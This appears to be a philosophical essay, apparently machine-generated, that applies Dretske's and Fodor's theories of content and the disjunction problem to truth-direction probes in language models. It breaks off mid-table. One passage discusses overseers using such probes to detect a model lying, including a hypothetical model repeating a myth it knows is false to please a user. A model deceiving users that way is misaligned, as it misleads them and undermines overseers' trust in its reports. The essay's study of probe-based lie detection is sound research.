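# Informational theories of content and the disjunction problem for truth directions in language models

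## Truth directions in language models and the question of what they represent

A truth direction is a direction in a large language model's internal activity along which its states for true statements separate from those for false ones. Researchers have reported such directions since about 2022, and several groups now use them to measure what a model believes. Whether that use is sound depends on what the direction represents. It might represent truth, or it might represent being widely believed, since nearly all the true statements that researchers use to find it are also widely believed.

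Informational theories of content try to explain why an internal state represents one thing and not another by appealing to the causal or statistical connection between the state and whatever brings it about. The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor gave these theories their best-known forms in the 1980s, and Fodor named their main difficulty the disjunction problem. If two kinds of thing bring a state about, the theories must explain why it represents one of them and not "one or the other". Neither man wrote about language models, and few later authors have fully extended the theories to truth directions, so much of the application is extrapolation.

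### How researchers find a truth direction

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two operations in each layer: one moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the other puts each token's list through a small neural network. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) study in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. With those numbers as coordinates, an activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where "direction" has its ordinary geometrical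 sense.

A language model's activation at each token can depend only on the text up to that point, so researchers usually record it at the closing full stop, when the whole statement has been processed. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prefer the full stop to the last word because activations at the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, cluster together whether or not they are true.

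Their recipe is short. Collect simple statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false). Run each through the model and record its activation at a chosen layer. Average the activations for the true statements to get μ⁺, and those for the false statements to get μ⁻. The truth direction is the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

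To classify a new statement with activation x, measure how far x lies along θ from the midpoint m of the two averages:

s(x) = θ · (x − m), where m = (μ⁺ + μ⁻) / 2

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The average true statement scores +|θ|²/2 and the average false one −|θ|²/2, which puts the natural threshold at zero. When a statement scores above the threshold, the direction fires for it. (Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean of the whole dataset, which comes to the same thing when half the statements are true.)

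Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Three true statements give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), and three false ones give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is θ = (3, 1) and their midpoint is m = (2.5, 1.5). A new statement at (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 4, so the direction fires. It does not fire for a statement at (1, 3), which scores −3.

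A classifier of this kind, trained on a model's activations from outside the model, is called a probe, and a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. The weights can come from the difference of means or, as in Poulis and colleagues' work, from logistic regression, which adjusts them until they predict the labels as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark point out that if some other property of the statements varies along a line that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its answer to avoid the interference. The resulting probe may classify well but point in a different direction from the one the model uses. Each layer also has its own candidate direction, and Poulis and colleagues found that those from early layers point differently from those from late layers, so "the truth direction" is shorthand for a set of candidates.

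Two checks suggest that the probe does not create the pattern it finds. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The scores lay between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 for the same model with its trained weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict truth from the wording of the statements alone, without a model, and the results were close to chance on most of the datasets. Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements, which pushed the model towards labelling them true, and *MURANO* (2026) has since reproduced this effect with nearly the same numbers. Together, these results indicate that the probe detects something that the model learned to compute in training and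 that affects its output, but they do not establish what it represents.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational item that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. In an example adapted from Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the numeral "2" is a vehicle and the number two is its content. Research on language models tends to blur this distinction. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post written for that field, traces some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a property of the input and for the part of the network that responds to it. With a truth direction, the vehicle is the state in which the activation lies far enough along θ. The recipe above concerns only the vehicle, so someone could know θ exactly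 and still not know its content.

A probe's classification errors should likewise be distinguished from a model's misrepresentations. A probe makes a classification error when its output disagrees with the label a researcher gave the statement. A model misrepresents when one of its states has a certain content and that content does not hold. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" inserted. At layers 4 to 10 the probes got the negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near zero, so they would classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. The probes may have been picking up something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some directions track "close association", as between Beijing and China, and Paris and France remain closely associated when "not" is inserted. If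 so, the probe misclassifies the statement, but the model's state at layer 7, for example, does not misrepresent Paris as lying outside France.

A probe can also classify a statement correctly when the model misrepresents it. Suppose a direction represents being widely believed, and it is active for a true statement that hardly anyone has heard of. The probe's output matches the label "true", but the model has wrongly represented the statement as widely believed. High accuracy therefore cannot show that a model's states are correct, because accuracy measures agreement with the labels, whereas a state's correctness depends on what it represents. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the related objections that labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned, and that an activation's distance from the threshold need not be a degree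 of belief.

"Content" is ambiguous here. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), following Chalmers, notes that an internal representation might stand for an object or a property, or for an entire proposition, which can be true or false. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

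A truth direction needs a content at each of these levels. The direction is the same for every statement, so it must stand for a general property, such as being true. A firing is a single event that occurs while the model processes a particular statement, and its content is that this statement has the property. If the property is truth, a firing for "The city of Paris is in France" represents either that the sentence is true or, more directly, that Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein use both readings, describing an internal representation of truth as a way for the model to "tag a sentence as true or false" but also wanting to measure belief about the state of the world that the sentence expresses. The first reading is about a string of words and the second is about a city, but as long as the sentence keeps its usual meaning, a firing is correct on one reading exactly when it is correct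 on the other.

Only individual firings of the direction can be mistaken, because the property of being true is not itself correct or incorrect. But we can't tell which firings are mistaken until we know which property the direction stands for. If that property is being widely believed, then when the direction fires for "Paris is in France", it represents a fact about people, that most of them think Paris is in France.

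### What a theory of content has to do

Researchers found the direction using the labels "true" and "false", but this makes it stand for truth only in the way that a highway authority's decision makes a red octagon stand for "stop". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls such meaning derived, since it depends on an arrangement among people who already have thoughts. Causal theories, including Dretske's and Fodor's, look for content that does not depend on anyone's arrangement. The model's activations, and whatever content they have, would have been the same if nobody had ever trained a probe.

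A theory of this kind is naturalistic, which means it has to explain content without using the notion of content or related notions such as meaning, reference and aboutness. It can't explain why a state represents dogs by saying that the state is about dogs. It may appeal to causes, probabilities, laws, a history of learning, or the state's effects on behaviour.

An informational theory of content also has to allow for error. Smoke means fire, and certain spots mean measles, in the sense philosophers call natural meaning. If the spots mean measles in this sense, the patient has measles, so natural meaning cannot be false. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is well, and thoughts are like sentences in this respect. The theory therefore has to start from natural meaning and explain how thoughts can be false.

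The usual example of the disjunction problem is a state that dogs cause, and that a fox sometimes causes in poor light. If the state represents dogs, it is mistaken when a fox causes it. But foxes also cause the state, so we could instead take it to represent "dog or fox", in which case there is no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution is generally accepted. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents the problem to machine-learning researchers as one that any theory of representation must face.

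### Three statements

The same difficulty arises for truth directions, with popular falsehoods in the place of foxes. Three statements bring it out.

The popular falsehood is "People use only ten per cent of their brains." Neuroscientists reject it, but many people believe it. It appears many times in a model's training text, where some writers assert it and others debunk it.

"The village of Kirkby Underwood is in Lincolnshire" is an example of an obscure truth. It has the same form as the statements about cities from which researchers extract truth directions. Few people outside that part of England have any opinion about it, and the fact rarely appears in text.

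The unwritten sum is "48,271,936,507 + 35,914,208,866 = 84,186,145,373," which is correct. There are about 8 × 10²¹ ordered pairs of eleven-digit numbers, far more than the number of words in any training set, so a pair picked at random has almost certainly never appeared in one. Nobody believed this sum in any ordinary sense before somebody worked it out. A model could not have learned that it is true from people's assertions and would have to calculate it.

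What each statement shows depends on the content one assigns to the direction. If it fires for the statement, is the firing correct?

| If the direction stands for… | Ten per cent of the brain | Kirkby Underwood | The unwritten sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | mistaken | correct | correct |
| widely believed | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| true or widely believed | correct | correct | correct |

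The table does not predict which statements the direction will fire for, so this has to be tested by experiment. The sum is an awkward case. The arithmetic in the datasets of Poulis and colleagues uses numbers below 100 ("37 + 15 = 52"), and even there true and false statements become separable only at later layers than simple facts do. With eleven digits, a model may get the sum wrong, or get it right without this being detectable along a direction found with statements about cities. A failure to fire is also hard to interpret. A probe with one threshold puts every statement on one side or the other, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* objects that a model may have too little information to support either a statement or its negation.

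Ordinary training data cannot distinguish between the rows. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell truth apart from closely related properties such as being commonly believed. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this is hard to fix because researchers need statements with settled truth values to train or test a probe, and settled truths also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. "Humans have free will" would be a useful test item, but researchers cannot label it because its truth value is not settled.

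The choice between the rows matters because people read these probes as measures of belief. Marks and Tegmark want a technique that determines whether a model believes a given statement, and Bao and colleagues describe an ideal probe in much the same terms. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses truth probes to measure how far models have come to believe false facts that researchers implanted in them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies them to falsehoods that people of another era believed, though it grants that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) targets a model's "default belief", the answer its assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The study discards every question that the assistant got wrong. This suits its aim of recovering knowledge the model demonstrably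 had, but it also removes any popular falsehood that the model accepts.

An overseer might use a truth direction to catch a model lying. Suppose the model tells a user that people use only ten per cent of their brains, the direction fires, and the overseer concludes that the model is sincere but misinformed. If the direction actually tracks whether a claim is widely believed, its firing shows only that the model represents the claim as popular. It would also fire if the model had classed the claim as a myth and was repeating it to please the user. The overseer could also suspect a lie when the model correctly places Kirkby Underwood in Lincolnshire, because the direction would not fire for a claim that few people have any belief about.

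## What it is for an internal state to carry information

Informational theories begin with natural meaning, which tree rings have just as smoke does. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old when it died, whether or not anyone counts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rings mean this only against a background of normal weather, because a tree may fail to add a ring in a very bad year. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to state exactly what this relation is, and then to explain knowledge and belief in terms of it.

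### Dretske's definition

Dretske borrowed from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which deals in averages over all the signals that a channel can transmit. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, objects that content has no average. There is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He therefore defined information for single signals. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

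P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a property s may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the reading, is 1. The information a signal carries can also depend on k. In chess, for example, news that a knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on a certain other square only for a player who already knows that every remaining square is occupied.

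These probabilities have to reflect lawful dependence. Suppose C happens to telephone D whenever A telephones B. D's ringing phone still carries no information about A, however long the coincidence lasts. A thermometer carries information about its own room because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. It carries no information about the room next door, even if that room is just as warm, because the reading does not depend on the temperature there.

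It follows that information cannot be false. If the probability that s is F is 1 given the signal, then s is F. Dretske says that misinformation is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. A gauge stuck at "half full" above an empty tank carries no information about how much petrol is in the tank. Since content can be false, information, like natural meaning, can't be the same thing as content.

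Dretske argues that people always judge the flow of information against a framework of stable conditions, which he calls channel conditions, and that they set the probability of a change in these at zero. Communication engineers do this when they treat a good instrument as noiseless. This is his reply to the objection that certainty seems impossible, since a voltmeter's spring could weaken or a prankster could tamper with its wires. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic, but he doesn't think it is arbitrary. For example, someone who watches Jimmy come through the door can't know that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny is rarely home at that hour.

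### Why the probability has to be 1

One of Dretske's objections to a probability threshold of 0.9 is that a signal could then carry the information that s is F and that s is G, each with probability 0.91, but not that s is both. He also wants information to be able to yield knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is.

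The most important objection here to a threshold below 1 is that it violates what Dretske calls the Xerox principle, which he accepts: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If A is 0.91 probable given B, and B is 0.91 probable given C, the probability of A given C may be as low as 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. Each link would then meet a threshold of 0.9, but the whole chain could fall short of it.

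*Probability and Information*, a reply to Dretske, accepts this consequence. It argues that information decays as it passes along a chain, as one would expect in the real world, and that people are right to be more sceptical of a conclusion the more kinds of evidence it depends on. This seems right about most actual chains, including the one that ends in a language model, but it means giving up the simple rule that a signal at the end of a chain carries whatever information went in at the beginning.

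### From nested information to content

A signal usually carries many pieces of information. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Dretske describes the less specific pieces as nested in the more specific ones. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Belief is different, since a person can believe that there is water in a glass and have no belief about oxygen.

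Dretske narrows all this information down to a single content by distinguishing two ways of carrying it, analog and digital. In his example, a photograph of a cup carries the information that there is coffee in it in analog form, because it can't show this without also showing roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries the same information in digital form, because it says nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee. A belief also carries its content in digital form. Someone who sees a large red apple and comes to believe "That is an apple" has discarded the size and the colour, and the semantic content of the belief is the most specific information left.

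Where two properties always go together, he adds a causal test. Every sample of water that a teacher shows a child also contains oxygen, so why has the child acquired the concept of water and not that of oxygen? Dretske's answer is that the child's response depends on the features of the samples that carry information about water, which the teacher can check by presenting rust. Later responses of the same type keep this content even when something else sets them off, and that is how false beliefs become possible. (What counts as the learning period for a language model is a question in its own right.)

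A truth direction fits the scheme fairly well. The whole activation for "The city of Paris is in France" is like the photograph, since other probes can recover other properties of the input from activations, such as grammatical number and tense. A firing is more like the sentence, because it has only two possible outcomes and leaves out which city the statement was about. If a firing carries the information that a statement is true, it also carries the nested information that the statement is true or widely believed, and "true" would be the content because it is more specific. This works only if the firing does carry the information that the statement is true.

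### From Paris to an activation

Dretske never discussed language models, but his definition shows what to look for in them. People believe that Paris is in France because it is, and some of them write it down in text that is later used to train a model. The model learns to predict this text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that training adjusts the weights (the numbers that set the strength of the model's internal connections) to make the token that actually came next more probable. When someone later enters "The city of Paris is in France", the input and the weights together produce an activation. The input determines which statement is at issue, and the weights supply whatever the model has learned about geography.

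On Dretske's definition, the activation carries information about the city only if each link in this chain, traced back from the activation to the city, has a probability of 1, but each link has exceptions.

| Given… | …it would have to be certain that… | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| a firing for the statement | the weights reflect a lesson that the statement holds | the direction may respond to closely associated words |
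| weights of that kind | the training text asserts the statement | the model may have generalised from similar statements |
| text that asserts the statement | its writers believed it | fiction, jokes, lies |
| writers who believed it | the statement is true | popular falsehoods |

The second row has a further complication because, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, training does not directly reward a model for representing truth. Its main phase rewards good predictions of text, and an optional later phase rewards responses that people or other AI systems rate highly. So the weights may also reflect what raters score highly.

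If each of the four probabilities is 0.95, and each stage depends on earlier stages only through the one just before it, the chain guarantees a probability of only 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, that the statement is true when the direction fires.

The problem in the last row is worse than this arithmetic suggests, because the errors there are not independent. Jokes and slips are scattered across the training text, so a large enough sample may outweigh them, but more text doesn't correct a mistake that many people share. Another thousand pages asserting that people use ten per cent of their brains would be further evidence that people believe this, but almost no further evidence that it is true. Even if the first three links were perfect, so that the firing carried the information that the writers believed the statement, it would not carry the information that the statement was true, because the writers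 could be wrong.

A defender of the strict definition could reasonably treat accurate writing as a channel condition for statements about well-known cities. Hardly anyone is mistaken about which country Paris is in, so we can hold the accuracy of the text fixed, as we do the voltmeter's spring, and a firing may then carry the information that the statement is true. This isn't reasonable for claims in general, because popular falsehoods turn up all the time, which makes them more like Johnny than like the prankster. Scarantino makes the same point about doorbells in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*. Even if the wiring is sound, children sometimes press the button and run away, so a ring doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door.

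So whether the same kind of firing carries the information that a statement is true depends on how reliable people are about the statement's subject. An overseer who reads the probe can't tell whether a given firing carries that information without already knowing something about the statement.

### Which correlation a probe measures

So far s has been the city and F has been the property of being in France. Paris is in France every time the model runs, so a probing experiment can't test whether the activation varies with the location of Paris. Instead, a researcher feeds the model a thousand different statements and checks whether the direction fires for the true ones. In Dretske's formula, s is now a statement drawn from the dataset and F is the property of being true. The results are evidence about the probability that a statement is true, given that the direction fires for it.

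Goldstein and Levinstein's main example doesn't have this feature. Othello-GPT is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Different lists of moves produce different boards, so the correlation holds across different states of the thing represented, whereas Paris is in France whatever text a model is given.

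To get the corresponding result for Paris, we would have to apply the thermometer test and ask whether the direction would still have fired for "Paris is in France" if Paris had not been in France. If Paris had belonged to Belgium for centuries, people would have written different things, training on that text would have produced different weights, and the direction would presumably not have fired. But if the border moved tomorrow, the direction would still fire in an existing model, because the model's weights depend on the past, just as the tree stump depends on past weather.

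Researchers cannot rerun history, but they have partial substitutes. They could compare a model trained before a country moved its capital with one trained afterwards, where the world and the text change together. They can also change the text alone, as *Believe It or Not* did by implanting false facts in models. If a firing changes with the text while the world stays the same, it depends on the world only through the text.

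Accuracy across statements is nevertheless evidence of some dependence. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that when a probe succeeds on inputs it never saw in training, the correlation it exploits is not a coincidence. If the direction sorts hundreds of new statements about cities correctly, something must connect its firings with geography. But the connection could be what people wrote about the cities, and on uncontroversial statements a direction that tracked what people wrote would be as accurate as one that tracked the facts.

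### Necessary truths

A true statement of the sum of two eleven-digit numbers is necessarily true, even if no one has ever written it down. Probability theory gives a necessary truth a probability of 1 whatever else one learns, so every signal meets the first half of Dretske's definition, which requires a probability of 1 given the signal. By this half alone, smoke above a forest would carry the information that the sum is correct. The second half requires a probability below 1 before the signal arrives, which excludes the smoke but also every other signal, so nothing can carry that information.

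Scarantino notes that the 1981 book contains a second definition, on which r carries the information that s is F when a law of nature or logic guarantees that s is F, given r. This definition drops the requirement about prior probability, so every signal once again carries every mathematical truth. Neither definition gives a firing for this sum any special connection to the sum.

Causal theories of content have a related problem with numbers, which are abstract and don't cause anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary. On this view, representations of mathematics may get their content in some other way, perhaps from their relations to other representations.

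Taking the statement as the source avoids the trivial result. Suppose someone draws a written sum at random from a pile in which half the answers are wrong. Each correct sum is necessarily correct, but the draw need not produce a correct one. A firing could therefore raise the probability that the drawn sum is correct. This information is about which sentence the person drew, and only indirectly about the numbers. It also reaches the activation by a different route from the information about Paris, because it doesn't pass through a writer's belief about the sum.

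### Weaker kinds of information

If Dretske's standard excluded only language models, it might be a useful way of telling them apart from minds. But it excludes almost everything. Scarantino lists a vervet monkey's eagle alarm, a frown, and tracks in the snow, none of which makes it certain that there is an eagle, an angry person or a deer. On Scarantino's alternative, a signal r carries information about whether s is F when it changes the probability, relative to background data d:

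P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

The amount, in bits, is

log₂ [P(s is F | r, d) / P(s is F | d)]

This quantity is positive when the signal raises the probability that s is F and negative when the signal lowers it. It differs from the signal's overall support for s being F, which is P(s is F | r, d). Dretske's definition requires the signal to raise the probability and the overall support to equal 1.

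Suppose a truth direction is tested on 500 true and 500 false statements, and fires for 450 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones. A statement picked at random from this set has a 0.5 probability of being true. If the direction fires, this rises to 450/500, or 0.9, so the firing carries log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, of information that the statement is true. If only one statement in ten were true and the rates of firing for true and false statements stayed the same, a firing would carry more information, log₂(0.5/0.1) or about 2.3 bits, but the statement would be only as likely to be true as false. Accuracy on a balanced dataset therefore doesn't show how far to trust a firing on a dataset with a different proportion of true statements.

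Mutual information averages these amounts over all the outcomes. With Z for the truth label and x for the activation,

I(Z; x) = H(Z) − H(Z | x)

where H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activation, and H(Z | x) is the average uncertainty afterwards. For a balanced dataset H(Z) is 1 bit. In the example above, learning whether the direction fires leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so firings and labels share about 0.53 bits.

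Harding uses this quantity to say what a probe establishes. A probe that gives probabilities has an average loss L, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. L can never be smaller than H(Z | x), apart from sampling error, so

I(Z; x) ≥ H(Z) − L

A loss of 0.2 bits on a balanced dataset therefore shows that the activations share at least 0.8 bits of information with the labels. They may share more, because a better probe might extract information that this one missed. A single activation has no mutual information with anything, since a quantity that never varies can't reduce uncertainty about another. It carries information only as one of a range of possible activations and relative to a way of decoding them. Harding measures how much it carries by the confidence of the probe's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right, so a confident wrong prediction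 counts as information on this measure, though Dretske would not call it that.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a direction carries information in Dretske's sense rather than only in the weaker ones. If a direction fires for 1,000 statements and all of them are true, its long-run error rate could still be 0.3 per cent, since a direction with that rate would make no errors in 1,000 statements about one time in twenty. More seriously, the estimate applies only to the kind of statement in the test set. A direction that fires only for true statements in a test set about cities could still fire for every popular falsehood about the brain.

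Goldstein and Levinstein use these weaker notions to connect probing with informational theories. If a classifier can almost always determine from a system's activations alone whether a cat is in front of the system, they conclude that the activations likely represent the cat and at the very least carry mutual information with the presence of cats. They add that if representation consists in carrying information, there is "no special barrier" to language models representing the world. That is a fair conclusion about the weaker notions, but a model can satisfy them very easily. The facts determine whether a given sentence is true, so any activation that preserves the sentence has the full 1 bit of mutual information with the labels, even if the model has done nothing to work out whether the sentence is true.

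Goldstein and Levinstein warn that, in the case of Othello, a powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training and compute the board itself. To avoid this, Harding prefers linear probes that are as small as possible, because they can compute little themselves. This seems to work for truth directions, since linear probes on a model with random weights did little better than chance.

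In the usual datasets, the firing of a truth direction raises both the probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is widely believed. Scarantino defines the informational content of a signal as the full list of possibilities whose probabilities the signal changes, along with how much it changes each probability and how strongly it supports each possibility overall. For a truth direction, this list would include both the statement's being true and its being widely believed. Scarantino leaves open how a theory of representation should get from this list to a single content.

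## The disjunction problem: true, or true-or-widely-believed

If a firing makes several things more probable, a theory of content needs a rule for choosing one of them. An obvious rule is to choose whatever the firing correlates with best. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) argued that this rule makes error impossible. He thought causal theories were the best hope for explaining representation, and he wanted to show their drawbacks rather than refute them.

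### Fodor's argument

Suppose that a state R represents whatever caused it. A picture can resemble a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist, but a cause has to be real. So if R's truth condition is S because S caused R, then S holds and R is true. A theory of this sort therefore gives a state a content only when that content is true.

The natural repair is to look at types of state instead of single occurrences. S usually causes states of type R, so on this proposal they all represent S, including the few that something else causes. Fodor calls these few "wild", and they count as errors. In the example of the dog and the fox, they are the states that a distant fox causes.

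But wild states have causes too. Distant foxes, like dogs, are sufficient to produce R, so R correlates better with "dog or distant fox" than with "dog". If a state represents what it correlates with best, the wild states are not errors after all. (Fodor states all this with the letters R, S and T. The dog and the fox come from later accounts, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's.)

Adapted to a truth direction, with popular falsehoods in the place of foxes, the argument runs:

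1. True statements cause the direction to fire.
2. Some popular falsehoods also cause it to fire.
3. They do so because they are widely believed.
4. A firing therefore correlates better with "true or widely believed" than with "true".
5. A state represents whatever it correlates with best.
6. So a firing represents the statement as true or widely believed.
7. So a firing for a popular falsehood is not a mistake.

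Anyone who thinks that the direction represents truth, and that it is sometimes wrong, has to reject something in the first five lines.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is that truth causes the direction to fire, but high accuracy shows only that firing and truth are correlated. Facts about Paris reached the model only through what people believed and wrote. If truth affects the direction only through belief, it is an earlier cause in the same chain rather than a second cause alongside belief. The unwritten sum would be a clearer case of truth causing a firing, since nobody's belief could have led the direction to fire. If the direction never fires for statements of that kind, "widely believed" looks like a better candidate for its content than the disjunction.

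Premise 2 is a matter for experiment, but the argument only requires that the direction would fire for popular falsehoods. Fodor points out that Dretske counts merely possible causes. In Dretske's example, a planet has both water and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that passes for water, and someone there learns the word "water" from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske held that this person's concept covers both liquids, presumably because real water would have produced the same response. By the same reasoning, a direction that would fire for popular falsehoods has the disjunctive content even if nobody ever enters one, so researchers can't escape the problem by leaving such falsehoods out of their datasets.

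Premise 3 seems to me the most doubtful as a claim about any particular model. "People use only ten per cent of their brains" is widely believed, but it also appears often in print, and its words often occur together. The direction could be responding to either of those properties instead. The difference matters a great deal to an overseer, but it hardly affects Fodor's argument, which requires only that the wild firings have some cause. We can substitute that cause for "widely believed" from premise 3 onwards.

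That flexibility is also a reason for suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists LSD and microelectrodes among the possible causes of a person's dog-state, and no one wants to include them in what the state represents. Adding θ to a model's activations, as Marks and Tegmark did, is similar to stimulating a brain with a microelectrode. If every cause counted, the direction would represent "true, or widely believed, or altered by a researcher".

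One remedy is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. This excludes the researcher's intervention, and it may exclude distant foxes too, because people rarely confuse foxes with dogs at close range in good light. Fodor replies that we can't say which conditions are normal unless we know what a thing is for. A thermometer is for measuring air temperature, so we can treat the vacuum in its tube as a background condition. The diameter of a coin in Fodor's pocket varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature, but there is no reason to say that it represents one and that the other is a background condition.

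Even if we had a satisfactory account of normal conditions, it is hard to see how it would exclude popular falsehoods. These are plain sentences that the model processes in the usual way, and similar sentences are common in the training text, so there is no abnormal condition comparable to bad light.

Premise 5 is what Fodor calls a sort of "principle of charity", because it interprets a state in whatever way makes it right most often. The phrase is associated with philosophers such as Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret people only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend a more limited charity for language models. They expect a belief-like representation to be accurate where the model is well placed to know the answer, much as we would trust a speaker of an unknown language about whether it is raining but not about monetary policy. The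 representation can still be wrong elsewhere, so we could use easy statements to fix its content as "true" and then count its firing for a popular falsehood as a mistake.

Easy statements can't determine that a direction's content is "true" rather than "widely believed" if the true ones are also widely believed and the false ones are not, because every such statement fits both contents equally well.

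### The rival contents

The direction could have at least four contents: "true", "widely believed", "true or widely believed", and "true and widely believed". If its content is "true and widely believed", it misrepresents whenever it fires for a popular falsehood or an obscure truth.

The problem remains even if the disjunction seems artificial. Roche and Sober remark in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* that the word "or" is something of a distraction, because the same puzzle arises with any broader content that is harder to get wrong. For example, "generally accepted as fact" would cover many of the same statements as "true or widely believed", but it doesn't sound like two concepts joined together.

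In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list eleven properties that a probe might have found instead of truth. Some are narrower than truth, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia", and others are broader, such as "true or asserted in textbooks" and "true or believed by most Westerners". They say that any of these properties would have produced impressive scores on the datasets they used.

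Herrmann and Levinstein give the reason in their later paper. Usable statements have to be settled facts, and on these "true" tends to coincide with properties such as "true and believed by most Westerners". Faulty labels can make the problem worse. One dataset that Levinstein and Herrmann used includes the statement that humans have five senses, which they note is not unambiguously true. If enough popular falsehoods were labeled "true", a probe that detected common belief would score better than one that detected truth.

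This argument is stronger against some of the rivals than against others. No one can confidently label a truth that nobody has verified, so "true and verifiable" will coincide with "true" on any usable dataset. But researchers can separate truth from popular belief by choosing the right statements. They can look up Kirkby Underwood in a gazetteer and check the claim about the brain against neuroscience, whatever most people think.

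Negation shows how such a separation works. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for simple statements from datasets compiled by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes were small neural networks, so they were not restricted to a single direction. On scientific facts not seen in training, their accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. Probes that were also trained on the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies reached only 53 to 60 per cent on the negated scientific facts.

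These scores give some indication of what the first set of probes had found. About half the negated statements were true, so a detector of "true and contains no negation" would have rejected them all and scored about 50 per cent. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18 per cent, because negation would have turned its 82 per cent of right answers into wrong ones. The actual scores lie between the two, so the probes were apparently still responding to whatever had made the original statement look true, but less consistently than before.

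Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels, using coherence instead. The probe had to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1 and are not close to a half. Levinstein and Herrmann tried this with simple statements and their negations. Their probes largely met the requirement but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, which suggests that the probe had learned to detect the negation.

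They also argue that no test of this kind could isolate truth. For any sentence x,

P(x is true and commonly believed) + P(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

and a similar equation holds for "true or commonly believed". A probe could therefore be perfectly coherent while tracking either property.

I think this concedes too much to the rivals. It works only if the probe treats the negated sentence as a comment on the original, so that a high score for "not x" means that x is false or not commonly believed. A direction that stands for one property would apply that property to the negated sentence in its own right. Take "People use only ten per cent of their brains" and its negation, and suppose that few people have ever considered the negation, let alone believed it. A perfect detector of each content would then behave differently:

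| Content | Fires for the popular falsehood | Fires for its negation |
|---|---|---|
| true | no | yes |
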